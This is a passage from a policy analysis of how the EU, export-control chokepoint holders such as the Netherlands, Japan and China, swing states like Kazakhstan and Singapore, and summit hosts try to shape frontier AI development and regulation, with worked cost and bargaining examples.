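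A large market's rules are harder to avoid when they apply to consumer sales, because consumers mostly stay where they are, while investors can move their capital away from a strict regulator. AI meets this condition well. The EU's AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them, so moving a data centre to Texas would not help. Siegmann and Anderljung add that demand must also hold up. If compliance makes AI products so expensive or so much worse that Europeans stop buying them, the market shrinks and companies have less reason to stay.

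Bradford gives the most weight to whether a product is hard to divide, because this explains why a company would apply an EU rule where no law requires it. Sometimes the reason is legal, since companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another. It can also be technical, as when engineers build privacy settings into a product's design, or economic, when making two versions costs too much. Some companies could separate their products but prefer not to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

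Experts disagree about whether a developer can comply with different AI rules in different markets, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph argues that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild their data storage and processing systems, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. European customers would get the full risk assessment, and others would get whatever their own law required. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the rules might eventually require changes to the models themselves. Iradukunda thinks the code already works this way, because its safety measures apply to the model throughout and adapting a model to each market would be expensive.

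A developer can limit its compliance with some of the code's duties to the EU, but not with others. It can easily give a technical summary to one regulator and withhold it from another. It cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities only in Europe, because the results apply to the same model everywhere. It can more easily vary its response to those results by region. If it retrains the model, everyone gets the safer version, but if it adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, it can switch the filter off outside the EU.

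### A developer's choice

A hypothetical example shows how these conditions combine. A developer earns a profit of 100 in the EU before compliance costs. Complying only in the EU costs 50, made up of 20 for compliance itself and 30 to build and maintain a separate version. Complying everywhere costs 35. If the developer leaves the EU, it earns nothing there.

| Situation | Separate EU version | Comply everywhere | Leave the EU | Best choice |
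|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU profit of 100 | 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 | 100 − 35 = 65 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| EU profit of 100, and worldwide compliance loses 40 in sales elsewhere | 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 | 100 − 35 − 40 = 25 | 0 | Separate EU version |
| EU profit of 40, and the same loss elsewhere | 40 − 20 − 30 = −10 | 40 − 35 − 40 = −35 | 0 | Leave |

Only the first situation produces a de facto Brussels Effect. The developer switches to a separate version once complying worldwide would reduce its sales elsewhere by more than 15, the difference between 65 and 50. It might lose those sales because customers dislike a more cautious model, or because a rival that skips the extra tests releases its model sooner.

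In the last row, the developer leaves because of both the smaller market and the lost sales elsewhere. If its EU profit were 40 and it lost no sales elsewhere, complying everywhere would still leave it with 5, so it would stay. A fairly small market can therefore spread a rule that is cheap to follow everywhere, but even a large market may fail to do so if the rule makes the product worse for customers elsewhere.

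The result also depends on the cost of a separate version. If Christoph is right that the two versions differ only in their documents, the separate version might cost 5 instead of 30. Complying only in the EU would then cost 25 in total, less than 35, so the rule would stay in Europe even with no lost sales.

A developer can also stay in the EU and ignore the rule. If the fine is 200 and the chance of being fined is 10%, the expected cost is 20, and the developer keeps 80 on average, more than the 65 it would keep by complying everywhere. If the chance is 25%, the expected cost rises to 50, and complying is better. Anything that makes enforcement less likely, including pressure from the developer's own government, therefore weakens the rule even if its text stays the same.

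### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung were writing in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release and two years before the Act became law. They tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels Effect were likely for parts of the Act, and that the EU would have more influence than the United States or China. They expected American regulation to be less strict. They thought Chinese rules would spread mainly through Chinese companies' products, or to governments that share the Communist Party's aims, because foreign companies already make separate products for China.

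Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about high-risk systems, which they estimated made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected that companies would probably apply EU rules abroad to medical devices and to some worker-management software, legal technology and biometric systems. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government software, which companies already adapt to each region. The original proposal had no special rules for what were then called foundation models, but they noted that legislators might add some. They also thought developers of these models might want anything built on them to meet EU requirements by default.

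Other analysts expected less. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* forecast effects outside Europe but only a limited Brussels Effect.

Nobody can judge the main part of the prediction until the high-risk duties apply. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first test of the prediction is now the rules for general-purpose models, which were a side issue in 2022.

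### Who signed the code

Most leading Western developers signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

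The signatures are weak evidence for Siegmann and Anderljung's view. American companies accepted detailed European expectations about their most advanced models when they could have refused to sign, as Meta did. But several of them had already published their own procedures for testing dangerous capabilities, and the code partly describes what they were doing anyway. Signing also gives a company a clearer way to show that it complies with a law that binds it whether or not it signs.

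A California law has since made the EU's influence harder to isolate. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that the California and EU laws differ even in the harms they cover. Still, state law now gives a developer in San Francisco a reason to do some of what the EU asks. Better evidence of a Brussels Effect would be a safeguard that only the EU requires and that developers also apply to users in other countries.

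### Late launches and missing products

Companies have sometimes kept AI products out of Europe, at least for a while. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months after its launch in the United States and Britain, once the company had answered questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until spring 2025. In September 2024, Meta released the Llama 3.2 models that can process images under a licence that excluded developers based in the EU.

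These cases resemble the second and third rows of the table more than the first, since the companies treated Europe differently instead of changing their products everywhere. But the AI Act was not the main cause. Google and Meta had disputes over privacy law, while Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own services. Siegmann and Anderljung had warned that this law and a related one on online content might have more effect than the AI Act on how big technology companies offer AI in Europe.

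Most of the delayed products eventually reached Europe, so companies still found the market worth entering. But European users and businesses had to wait for the products, and a government that wants its companies to adopt AI quickly may hesitate to make rules that prolong such delays.

### Enforcement and American pressure

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order developers to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request for information is the mildest of these powers and the natural one to use first. Answering a request is weak evidence that a company has accepted European authority, because the developer has to hand over documents but doesn't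 have to change its model. An American developer's response to an order it opposes would be a much better test.

American officials have tried to deter other governments from setting rules for American companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

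This pressure may have contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties, but the Commission also had reasons at home. In July 2025 European business leaders asked for simpler rules that were friendlier to innovation. The Commission replied that it would keep to the legal timetable, according to RANE's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025). It proposed the postponement four months later, a few days before Lutnick's demand. The high-risk duties also fall on many European companies, such as makers of medical devices and machinery. If the Commission had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would probably have delayed the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to American developers, but it left those in place. The Omnibus did make a smaller change by removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, which keeps the code voluntary for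 Meta and other companies that refused it.

American pressure may have had more effect on how firmly the Commission intends to use its powers. Outsiders will learn little about that until a serious dispute arises.

### Have other governments copied the Act?

European policymakers meant the Act to be a model for other countries. *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish research institute Real Instituto Elcano, reports that they expected the size of the EU market and the advantage of moving first to persuade other governments, but that reactions abroad were mixed. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators. Peru had passed two AI laws resembling the EU's, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Brazil's was still in committee in July 2026.

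Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* that experimentalist governance describes the Act's influence better than the Brussels Effect does. On this view, the EU has produced one approach among several, and its dealings with regulators elsewhere are more cooperative and open-ended than the Brussels Effect implies. This would explain why a country might take one idea from the Act and reject the rest. Testing this explanation requires comparing individual rules, because two laws can look alike in a summary but impose very different duties.

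Schwab and colleagues made this comparison for general-purpose AI. Their sample has nineteen countries and other jurisdictions, plus the EU itself:

- Europe: France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan
- the Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru
- Africa and the Middle East: Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

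By the study's definition, none of them has a frontier developer. The researchers chose the sample partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so it does not represent all middle powers. France and Germany are subject to EU law, which leaves seventeen jurisdictions that could choose whether to copy the EU.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for rules on four matters: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who had to do what, whether the document was binding and how strong its wording was. They used AI models to find and code many of the passages, and checked each one against the original text. The final dataset contains 382 rules from 101 documents and 205 confirmed absences, which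 they recorded when a complete search found nothing.

Most jurisdictions address the same subjects as the EU, but few impose comparable duties. Only 85 of the 382 rules, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Many governments have adopted the idea of high-risk uses, but none in the sample has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how someone uses AI and only 24 what a system can do. Outside the EU, no binding rule in the sample that is already in force requires developers to report serious incidents.

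South Korea's law comes closest to the EU's. It places duties on developers and uses a computing power threshold, but sets it at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. In the EU, passing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer may contest. In Korea, a model must also meet two other conditions, one on how advanced it is and one on how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they classify a Korean provision as such a duty.

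Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with stronger duties on developers, but none has passed. A Chilean expert told the researchers that the government's text closely followed the EU Act, and that business, academics and civil society had all opposed the text at public hearings. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own on general-purpose AI. An expert reviewer attributed this to Switzerland's reliance on the EU Act's reach beyond the EU, so the EU may have influenced the country by giving it a reason not to legislate.

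These results count against the prediction that other governments would copy the Act, at least for general-purpose models, but the method has limits. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well. They also coded what documents require, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it has no legal force. The study excludes the United States and China, so it cannot test Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation that China was more likely than the United States to copy EU rules.

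### Leicht's criticism and a reply

Some critics think middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier developers through regulation. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht argued that the attempt was failing and had begun to do harm. He was addressing people who work on AI safety, many of whom had supported the EU AI Act because it could change how American companies develop their models.

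Leicht accepts that the code's safety and security chapter is an effective way to implement the Act. But he expects that when a rule becomes a real burden, the developer will call on the US administration, and the EU will give way because it fears retaliation. He also thinks that market power works best the first time. Officials could build up the GDPR's requirements while few politicians abroad were paying attention, but AI is now a matter of national strategy, and the US government watches anyone who regulates American technology companies. Bradford's account partly supports this, since she says the effect has long been an unintended by-product of rules the EU made for its own market.

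Leicht thinks the harm is partly political, because American opponents of AI safety can dismiss it as a European import. He adds that governments using their limited influence on foreign developers have less left to help their own citizens. He would rather they prepare for criminal misuse of AI and for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to American companies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly advise middle powers to compete at adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. Dean Ball helped write *America's AI Action Plan*, which also aims to get other countries to adopt American systems.

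Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have largely made this change already. Most of the rules in their dataset concern how banks, public bodies, online platforms and other organisations use AI, and few apply to developers. Such rules can be effective because the regulator already has power over the organisation. The United Arab Emirates' central bank's AI guidance for banks is non-binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. The researchers also think governments can close some gaps without waiting for a treaty, for instance by giving their AI institutes power to act on test results. One of the researchers works at The Future Society, which helped lead a campaign for international "red lines" on AI that Leicht criticises.

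Oladimeji made a different objection in an online discussion of Leicht's essay. He argued that domestic work and global safety cannot be separated, because a Nigerian official who understands how AI systems fail can both protect Nigerians and contribute more to international negotiations.

The reply answers the charge that middle powers waste their influence on developers, but it also confirms that most of them have very little influence. The EU is the exception, and Leicht's case against it rests on a forecast. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only two months, and the largest delay so far is to rules for high-risk systems, not the frontier models he had in mind.

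Following his advice to adopt AI faster would also change the EU's position as a regulator. If European companies and governments buy more AI, developers earn more in Europe and have more to lose by leaving. In the example, the EU profit would be well above 100. But a hospital or tax office that depends on an American model would also have more to lose if the developer withdrew it, and the Commission would have to consider that before ordering a change.

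## What leverage do suppliers and unaligned countries have?

Developers of advanced AI need machines, chips, minerals, electricity and money from several countries, and some of these have only one or two suppliers. A government with authority over such a supplier controls a chokepoint, a stage where it can hold up the rest of the supply chain. This gives it leverage even over the United States, whether or not it has AI companies or a large market of its own. Countries without a chokepoint can still have some leverage if they delay giving their support when the United States and China both want it.

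### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of this kind of power. They argue that global networks are usually lopsided. Newcomers connect to the hubs that already have the most users, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Many scholars had expected trade and communications to make countries depend on each other fairly evenly.

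A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that can compel the hub to cooperate.

One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but the Belgian government made neither decision. A country can host a hub and still have little control over how other governments use it.

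### Who holds the chokepoints in AI

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Japanese companies make much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around nine-tenths of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. South Korea, mainly through Samsung and SK Hynix, has over 60% of the market for memory chips, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026).

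China's leverage comes from minerals. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets in motors, disk drives and missiles. It also produced 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to American government estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

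The Gulf states have energy and capital, which are easier to replace. A developer can build its data centre elsewhere or find another investor, though perhaps not as quickly. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with one of the AI superpowers as one of four approaches open to middle powers, and gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. The country gets advanced technology quickly, and its investments help reinforce American dominance, but it has few options if American priorities change. The Emirati company G42, for instance, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

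Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that other middle powers build secure data centres for frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed access to the developers' models. But a developer can only guarantee what its own government allows. Anthropic extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the suspension in June.

### The Dutch and Japanese export controls

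In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for sales to China of American equipment for making advanced chips. Chinese manufacturers could have bought similar machines from the Dutch company ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron, so American officials spent the following months persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict them too. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023. In September the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines. It had kept ASML's newer generation, the extreme ultraviolet machines, out of China since 2019, also after American lobbying.

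Both governments said they were protecting national security, and they had their own reasons to worry about China's military use of chips. But they acted soon after Washington pressed them, and at a cost to their own companies, which is fairly good evidence of American influence.

In return, the Netherlands and Japan kept some control over their own trade. The Dutch list left out many older machines, and Chinese customers bought so many of them that China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. In December of that year, the United States extended its own controls to more foreign-made equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which could keep licensing their own exports. South Korea and Taiwan got no such exemption. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government gained a say in American AI policy, and there is no public sign that they asked for one.

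### China's rare-earth controls

China used its chokepoint directly against the United States. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, some carmakers ran short of magnets and had to stop production. The licences also had a panopticon effect, because foreign companies had to tell Chinese officials what they made with the materials and who their customers were.

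By July both countries had lowered their tariffs, and Washington had lifted a recent restriction on selling chip-design software to China. In October Beijing announced much broader controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later, in South Korea, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls and a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States reduced its tariffs and suspended a new export rule.

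The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping make Washington back down. In November 2026, Beijing extended both suspensions into January 2027, so it can soon make the same threat again.

The threat has not stopped new American restrictions, however. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry said this violated what the two leaders had agreed and warned of countermeasures. But carrying out the threat would also hurt China. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* advised Beijing not to reimpose its rare-earth controls because doing so would destroy the truce.

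### Why the results differed

The Netherlands depends on the United States for part of the chipmaking equipment that gives it leverage. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for the company's best machines, and the United States claims legal authority over many foreign products made with American technology. It used this authority in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. By contrast, China's rare-earth industry covers every stage from the mine to the finished magnet and needs little that the United States could withhold.

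Magnets also run out quickly. A car factory may have only a few weeks' supply, while a chip factory can keep using its existing lithography machines for years. A government that stops selling the machines therefore does most of its damage slowly, which gives the other side time to adjust or retaliate.

The Netherlands and Japan also rely on the United States for their defence, so threatening to withhold equipment from American chipmakers would have meant threatening their main protector. China does not face this constraint because it does not depend on American protection.

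The cases differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. The Netherlands and Japan never tried to use their chokepoints against Washington, so nobody knows what they could have won. Taiwan and South Korea, which also depend on American technology and protection, haven't tried either. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own export-control list in June 2025.

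Using a chokepoint also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mining company and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and others. American officials said it aimed to reduce the group's "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could exploit to apply pressure. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that opponents were using dependency "as a leash".

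Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that Pax Silica had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by the summer of 2026. Bean considers the group promising but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its members include most of the countries outside China that control a chokepoint. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands, Qatar and the UAE among the members.

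In November the United States and nine partners went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. They agreed to work together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of AI technology. The State Department's announcement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

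The partners would become less dependent on China, but they would still depend on American models.

### Technological swing states

Some countries may gain influence by not committing firmly to either the United States or China. In a study presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, calls them "technological swing states". They have substantial technical and political capacity and deal with both powers, but are not strong enough to impose rules on everyone else.

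Tran argues that regulators check procedures, through audits, certificates and required documents, because even developers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. The United States and China also cannot reliably verify each other's claims about their AI systems. A capable country that both sides trust could influence the rules by running the checks or helping to make different national rules compatible.

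The paper compares three countries, each with its own strategy:

- South Korea delays. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it is an American ally and its factories use American equipment. It obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants with that equipment.
- Singapore chooses a partner for each task. It works with the United States, China and the EU on separate projects, and uses its data centres, submarine cables and reputation for sound regulation to promote standards that work in several markets.
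- India tries to change what the debate is about. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it emphasised development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

Tran uses a structured comparison to trace how each country acted, and borrows terms from network theory but does not measure anyone's position in a network. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a first exploration and that the paper gives little attention to companies, the EU or other emerging powers such as Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the UAE. Tran also does not claim that the governments followed these strategies deliberately, or that a more central position always brings more leverage.

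The evidence for South Korea is the most concrete, but it mostly shows that the country gained time. Tran noted in early 2026 that the waivers depended on American discretion. The United States had announced their withdrawal in August 2025 and later replaced them with annual permits. Tran also counts it as a success that South Korea was placed in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Framework, an American plan for rationing advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped that plan in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

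In India's case, it is hard to show that the summit caused the later language, since many developing countries had their own reasons to ask for it. Tran gives no case in which the United States and China both accepted an AI certificate or audit from a swing state, which would be the clearest evidence for the theory.

South Korea, Singapore and India, Tran's three examples, all signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The declaration is non-binding and they can still cooperate with China, but all three have moved closer to the United States on AI supply chains.

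### Kazakhstan joins both sides

Kazakhstan has tested how far a country can go without choosing between the United States and China. Its AI minister signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026. Three weeks later, in Shanghai, Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO, the China-led AI organisation. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at China's main AI conference and spoke second. By October, 25 countries had signed the declaration, and Kazakhstan was the only one of them in WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

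Kazakhstan has mineral reserves that the United States wants, but it badly needs American technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. An American company plans to install 100,000 AI processors in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, at a cost of $10 billion. China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI infrastructure.

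In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a warning to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, which summarises the Reuters report, the draft says that membership of Pax Silica cannot coexist with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and that governments should "choose deliberately". The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it, and the State Department declined to comment.

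Anna Sytnik's column *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, points out that WAICO's founding agreement does not forbid members from also belonging to Pax Silica, and that Washington has only drafted a demand, with no procedure for expelling a member. Kazakhstan has therefore broken no formal rule. In early October, it was still signing agreements with its American data-centre partner. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration the following month, but neither did most other Pax Silica members, so this is not evidence that it was punished.

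Kazakhstan has so far kept its access to both suppliers. But if the United States refused the export licences for Ekibastuz, neither Kazakhstan's minerals nor its WAICO membership would give it an obvious replacement for the Nvidia chips.

### Singapore waits

Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and has also been invited to join WAICO. Josephine Teo, its digital minister, told Parliament on 9 September that the government was considering the invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). She said that comparing the two groups directly was less meaningful than looking at Singapore's whole relationship with each partner. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *新加坡将考虑世界人工智能合作组织邀请* (2026), she also thought it was still hard to tell which standards bodies would become influential. She wanted to make different standards compatible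 where possible.

Singapore gave up very little by answering this way. The answer kept the Chinese invitation open without giving Washington another case like Kazakhstan's to deal with. Two months later, Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Among Singapore's neighbours, Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar joined WAICO at its founding, while Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste did not. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes this to their different development needs, regulations and technology partners, and finds no clear division into two camps. Most of them have less to offer the superpowers than Singapore does, and those that need training or equipment now may be less able to wait.

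### Proposals to pool leverage

Several think tanks proposed in 2026 that middle powers should combine their resources. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, has the most detailed plan for a group. It proposes that the EU work with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to develop their own advanced AI. They would share research, especially on approaches that differ from those of the leading American and Chinese companies, and give each other access to computing power. They would also offer their systems to poorer countries, which must often choose between American and Chinese ones.

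The EU would contribute access to its planned AI "gigafactories", data centres with up to 100,000 advanced chips. It intends to spend €20 billion on them. The other members would pay for access and open their own facilities in return. The spending is large for public research, but Kazakhstan alone plans to install as many chips at Ekibastuz. Nvidia would probably supply most of the European chips as well, so the club would still need American export licences.

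Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that together they can keep a real choice between the two. To do so, they would mainly need to pool their bargaining power as customers and partners. If they all insisted on their right to deal with both sides, Washington would find it harder to punish one of them. This would hurt any country that had to turn down a good exclusive offer for the sake of the others.

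In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put more emphasis on what each country can do for itself. They describe four possible futures, which depend on how fast the best AI improves and how far it is ahead of open or cheap alternatives. They think a position at a chokepoint would be valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable in "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast, the gap is large and Washington restricts access to the best models. Gaining such a position requires an early investment that may fail. They cite Taiwan's decision to invest in semiconductors in the early 1980s as one that succeeded.

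The names of the other three scenarios suggest the remaining combinations of speed and gap. The proposals would probably fare differently in each:

| Scenario | Progress and gap | Shared research and computing | A choice of two suppliers | A chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast, large | Club falls behind unless a new approach succeeds | Of little use if China also lags | Most valuable |
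| Tiered Access | Slow, large | Most useful, as the club has time to catch up | Of limited use | Valuable for keeping access |
| Transform or Die | Fast, small | Useful mainly for running open models | Useful | Less needed for access |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow, small | Few advantages over cheap open models | Useful | Least needed for access |

The technological gap was small in late 2025, which favours buying from several suppliers, except in fields such as cybersecurity, where even a short lag matters. Chokepoints take years to build, so a government cannot wait to see how the gap changes before starting on one.

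To bargain with Washington on equal terms, a club would have to include the countries that control lithography machines, advanced chips and memory. Together they could stop most production of Nvidia's processors. But they would lose their own supply of those processors and put their defence ties at risk, and any member could make a separate deal. Of the six countries that ECFR wants the EU to work with, only Canada is outside Pax Silica. The other five (Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea) have signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the EU is also a member of Pax Silica.

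### Access and rules

In the clearest case of a supplier changing a rule, the United States suspended an export rule under its 2025 truce with China. The rule would have extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on a US trade blacklist. China's leverage therefore changed American law for a time, but only on who could buy American technology, not on how developers test their models, what they must disclose or which uses governments prohibit.

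South Korea's waivers, the Dutch and Japanese exemptions and the Gulf states' purchases all concern access too. The United States also lifted its June restrictions on foreign users of Anthropic's models, but it is unclear whether supplier pressure contributed.

On AI regulation, the United States has mostly influenced these countries rather than the other way around. The countries that signed the American statement in June committed to policies that promote growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Some of them, such as Japan and India, already preferred light rules, so they may have given up nothing. ECFR leaves governance for a later stage of its club because most middle powers are more interested in innovation.

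Suppliers may have had little effect on the rules partly because they have not tried to change them. The Netherlands could, in principle, sell its chipmaking machines only to chipmakers whose customers accept independent safety tests, and South Korea could do the same with memory chips. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

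## What does a country gain by convening others and supplying expertise?

Norway and Finland control no chokepoint in the AI supply chain, but in September 2026 they persuaded leaders from eighteen other countries and the European Commission to ask for stricter testing of frontier AI models and to consider an international institution to oversee them. Britain, Japan, Canada and France have also started international initiatives on AI without leading in the technology.

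A government can offer other states a meeting worth attending or knowledge they lack. Young would call the government that organises the meeting an entrepreneurial leader and the one that supplies the knowledge an intellectual leader. Both roles cost far less than a chip industry, so many governments attempt them, and other states can often ignore the results.

### What a convener controls

The host of a meeting decides whom to invite. Britain invited China to Bletchley Park in 2023 despite objections from some British politicians, including former prime minister Liz Truss, and both China and the United States signed the resulting declaration. A host can also invite companies, which have no seat in most intergovernmental bodies.

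The host usually writes the first draft. Other delegations then have to object to particular sentences instead of proposing a text of their own, and most have few officials who can spend weeks on the wording. Sentences that nobody feels strongly about stay as the host wrote them.

Hosts also set the agenda. The British focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* shows that the French organisers of the 2025 summit kept that subject but added the sharing of benefits, independent access to AI resources and sovereignty. India, the next host, emphasised development. President Emmanuel Macron opened his speech there by praising India's digital infrastructure, which lets a Mumbai street vendor take instant payments, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026).

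A meeting ends after a day or two, but its host can influence the subject for years by finding or creating a body with staff and a budget to continue the work. Without one, follow-up on the agreed text depends on individuals remembering it.

A convener that wants more signatures generally has to accept a weaker text. Suppose four states prefer rules with a strictness of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The host prefers 7, and each state will sign any text within 3 points of its own preference. If the host proposes 7, the states at 4, 6 and 8 sign and the state at 2 refuses. If it proposes 5, all four sign. The host can also propose 7 and not invite the state at 2, which avoids a public refusal but still leaves that state outside the agreement. If most frontier developers are in the state at 2, the host has to choose between weaker rules than it wants and an agreement that leaves out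 most of those developers.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration agreeing to investigate the possible "catastrophic" harms of AI and to support an international network of research on frontier safety (Deseret News, 2023). The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, along with the European Union (Computer Weekly). The declaration set no rules for developers. In a separate understanding, the leading companies and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed that governments would help test new models before and after release. Britain also announced that South Korea and France would host the next summits.

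South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Before the Paris summit, each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if it could not reduce them enough. China did not sign the ministers' statement.

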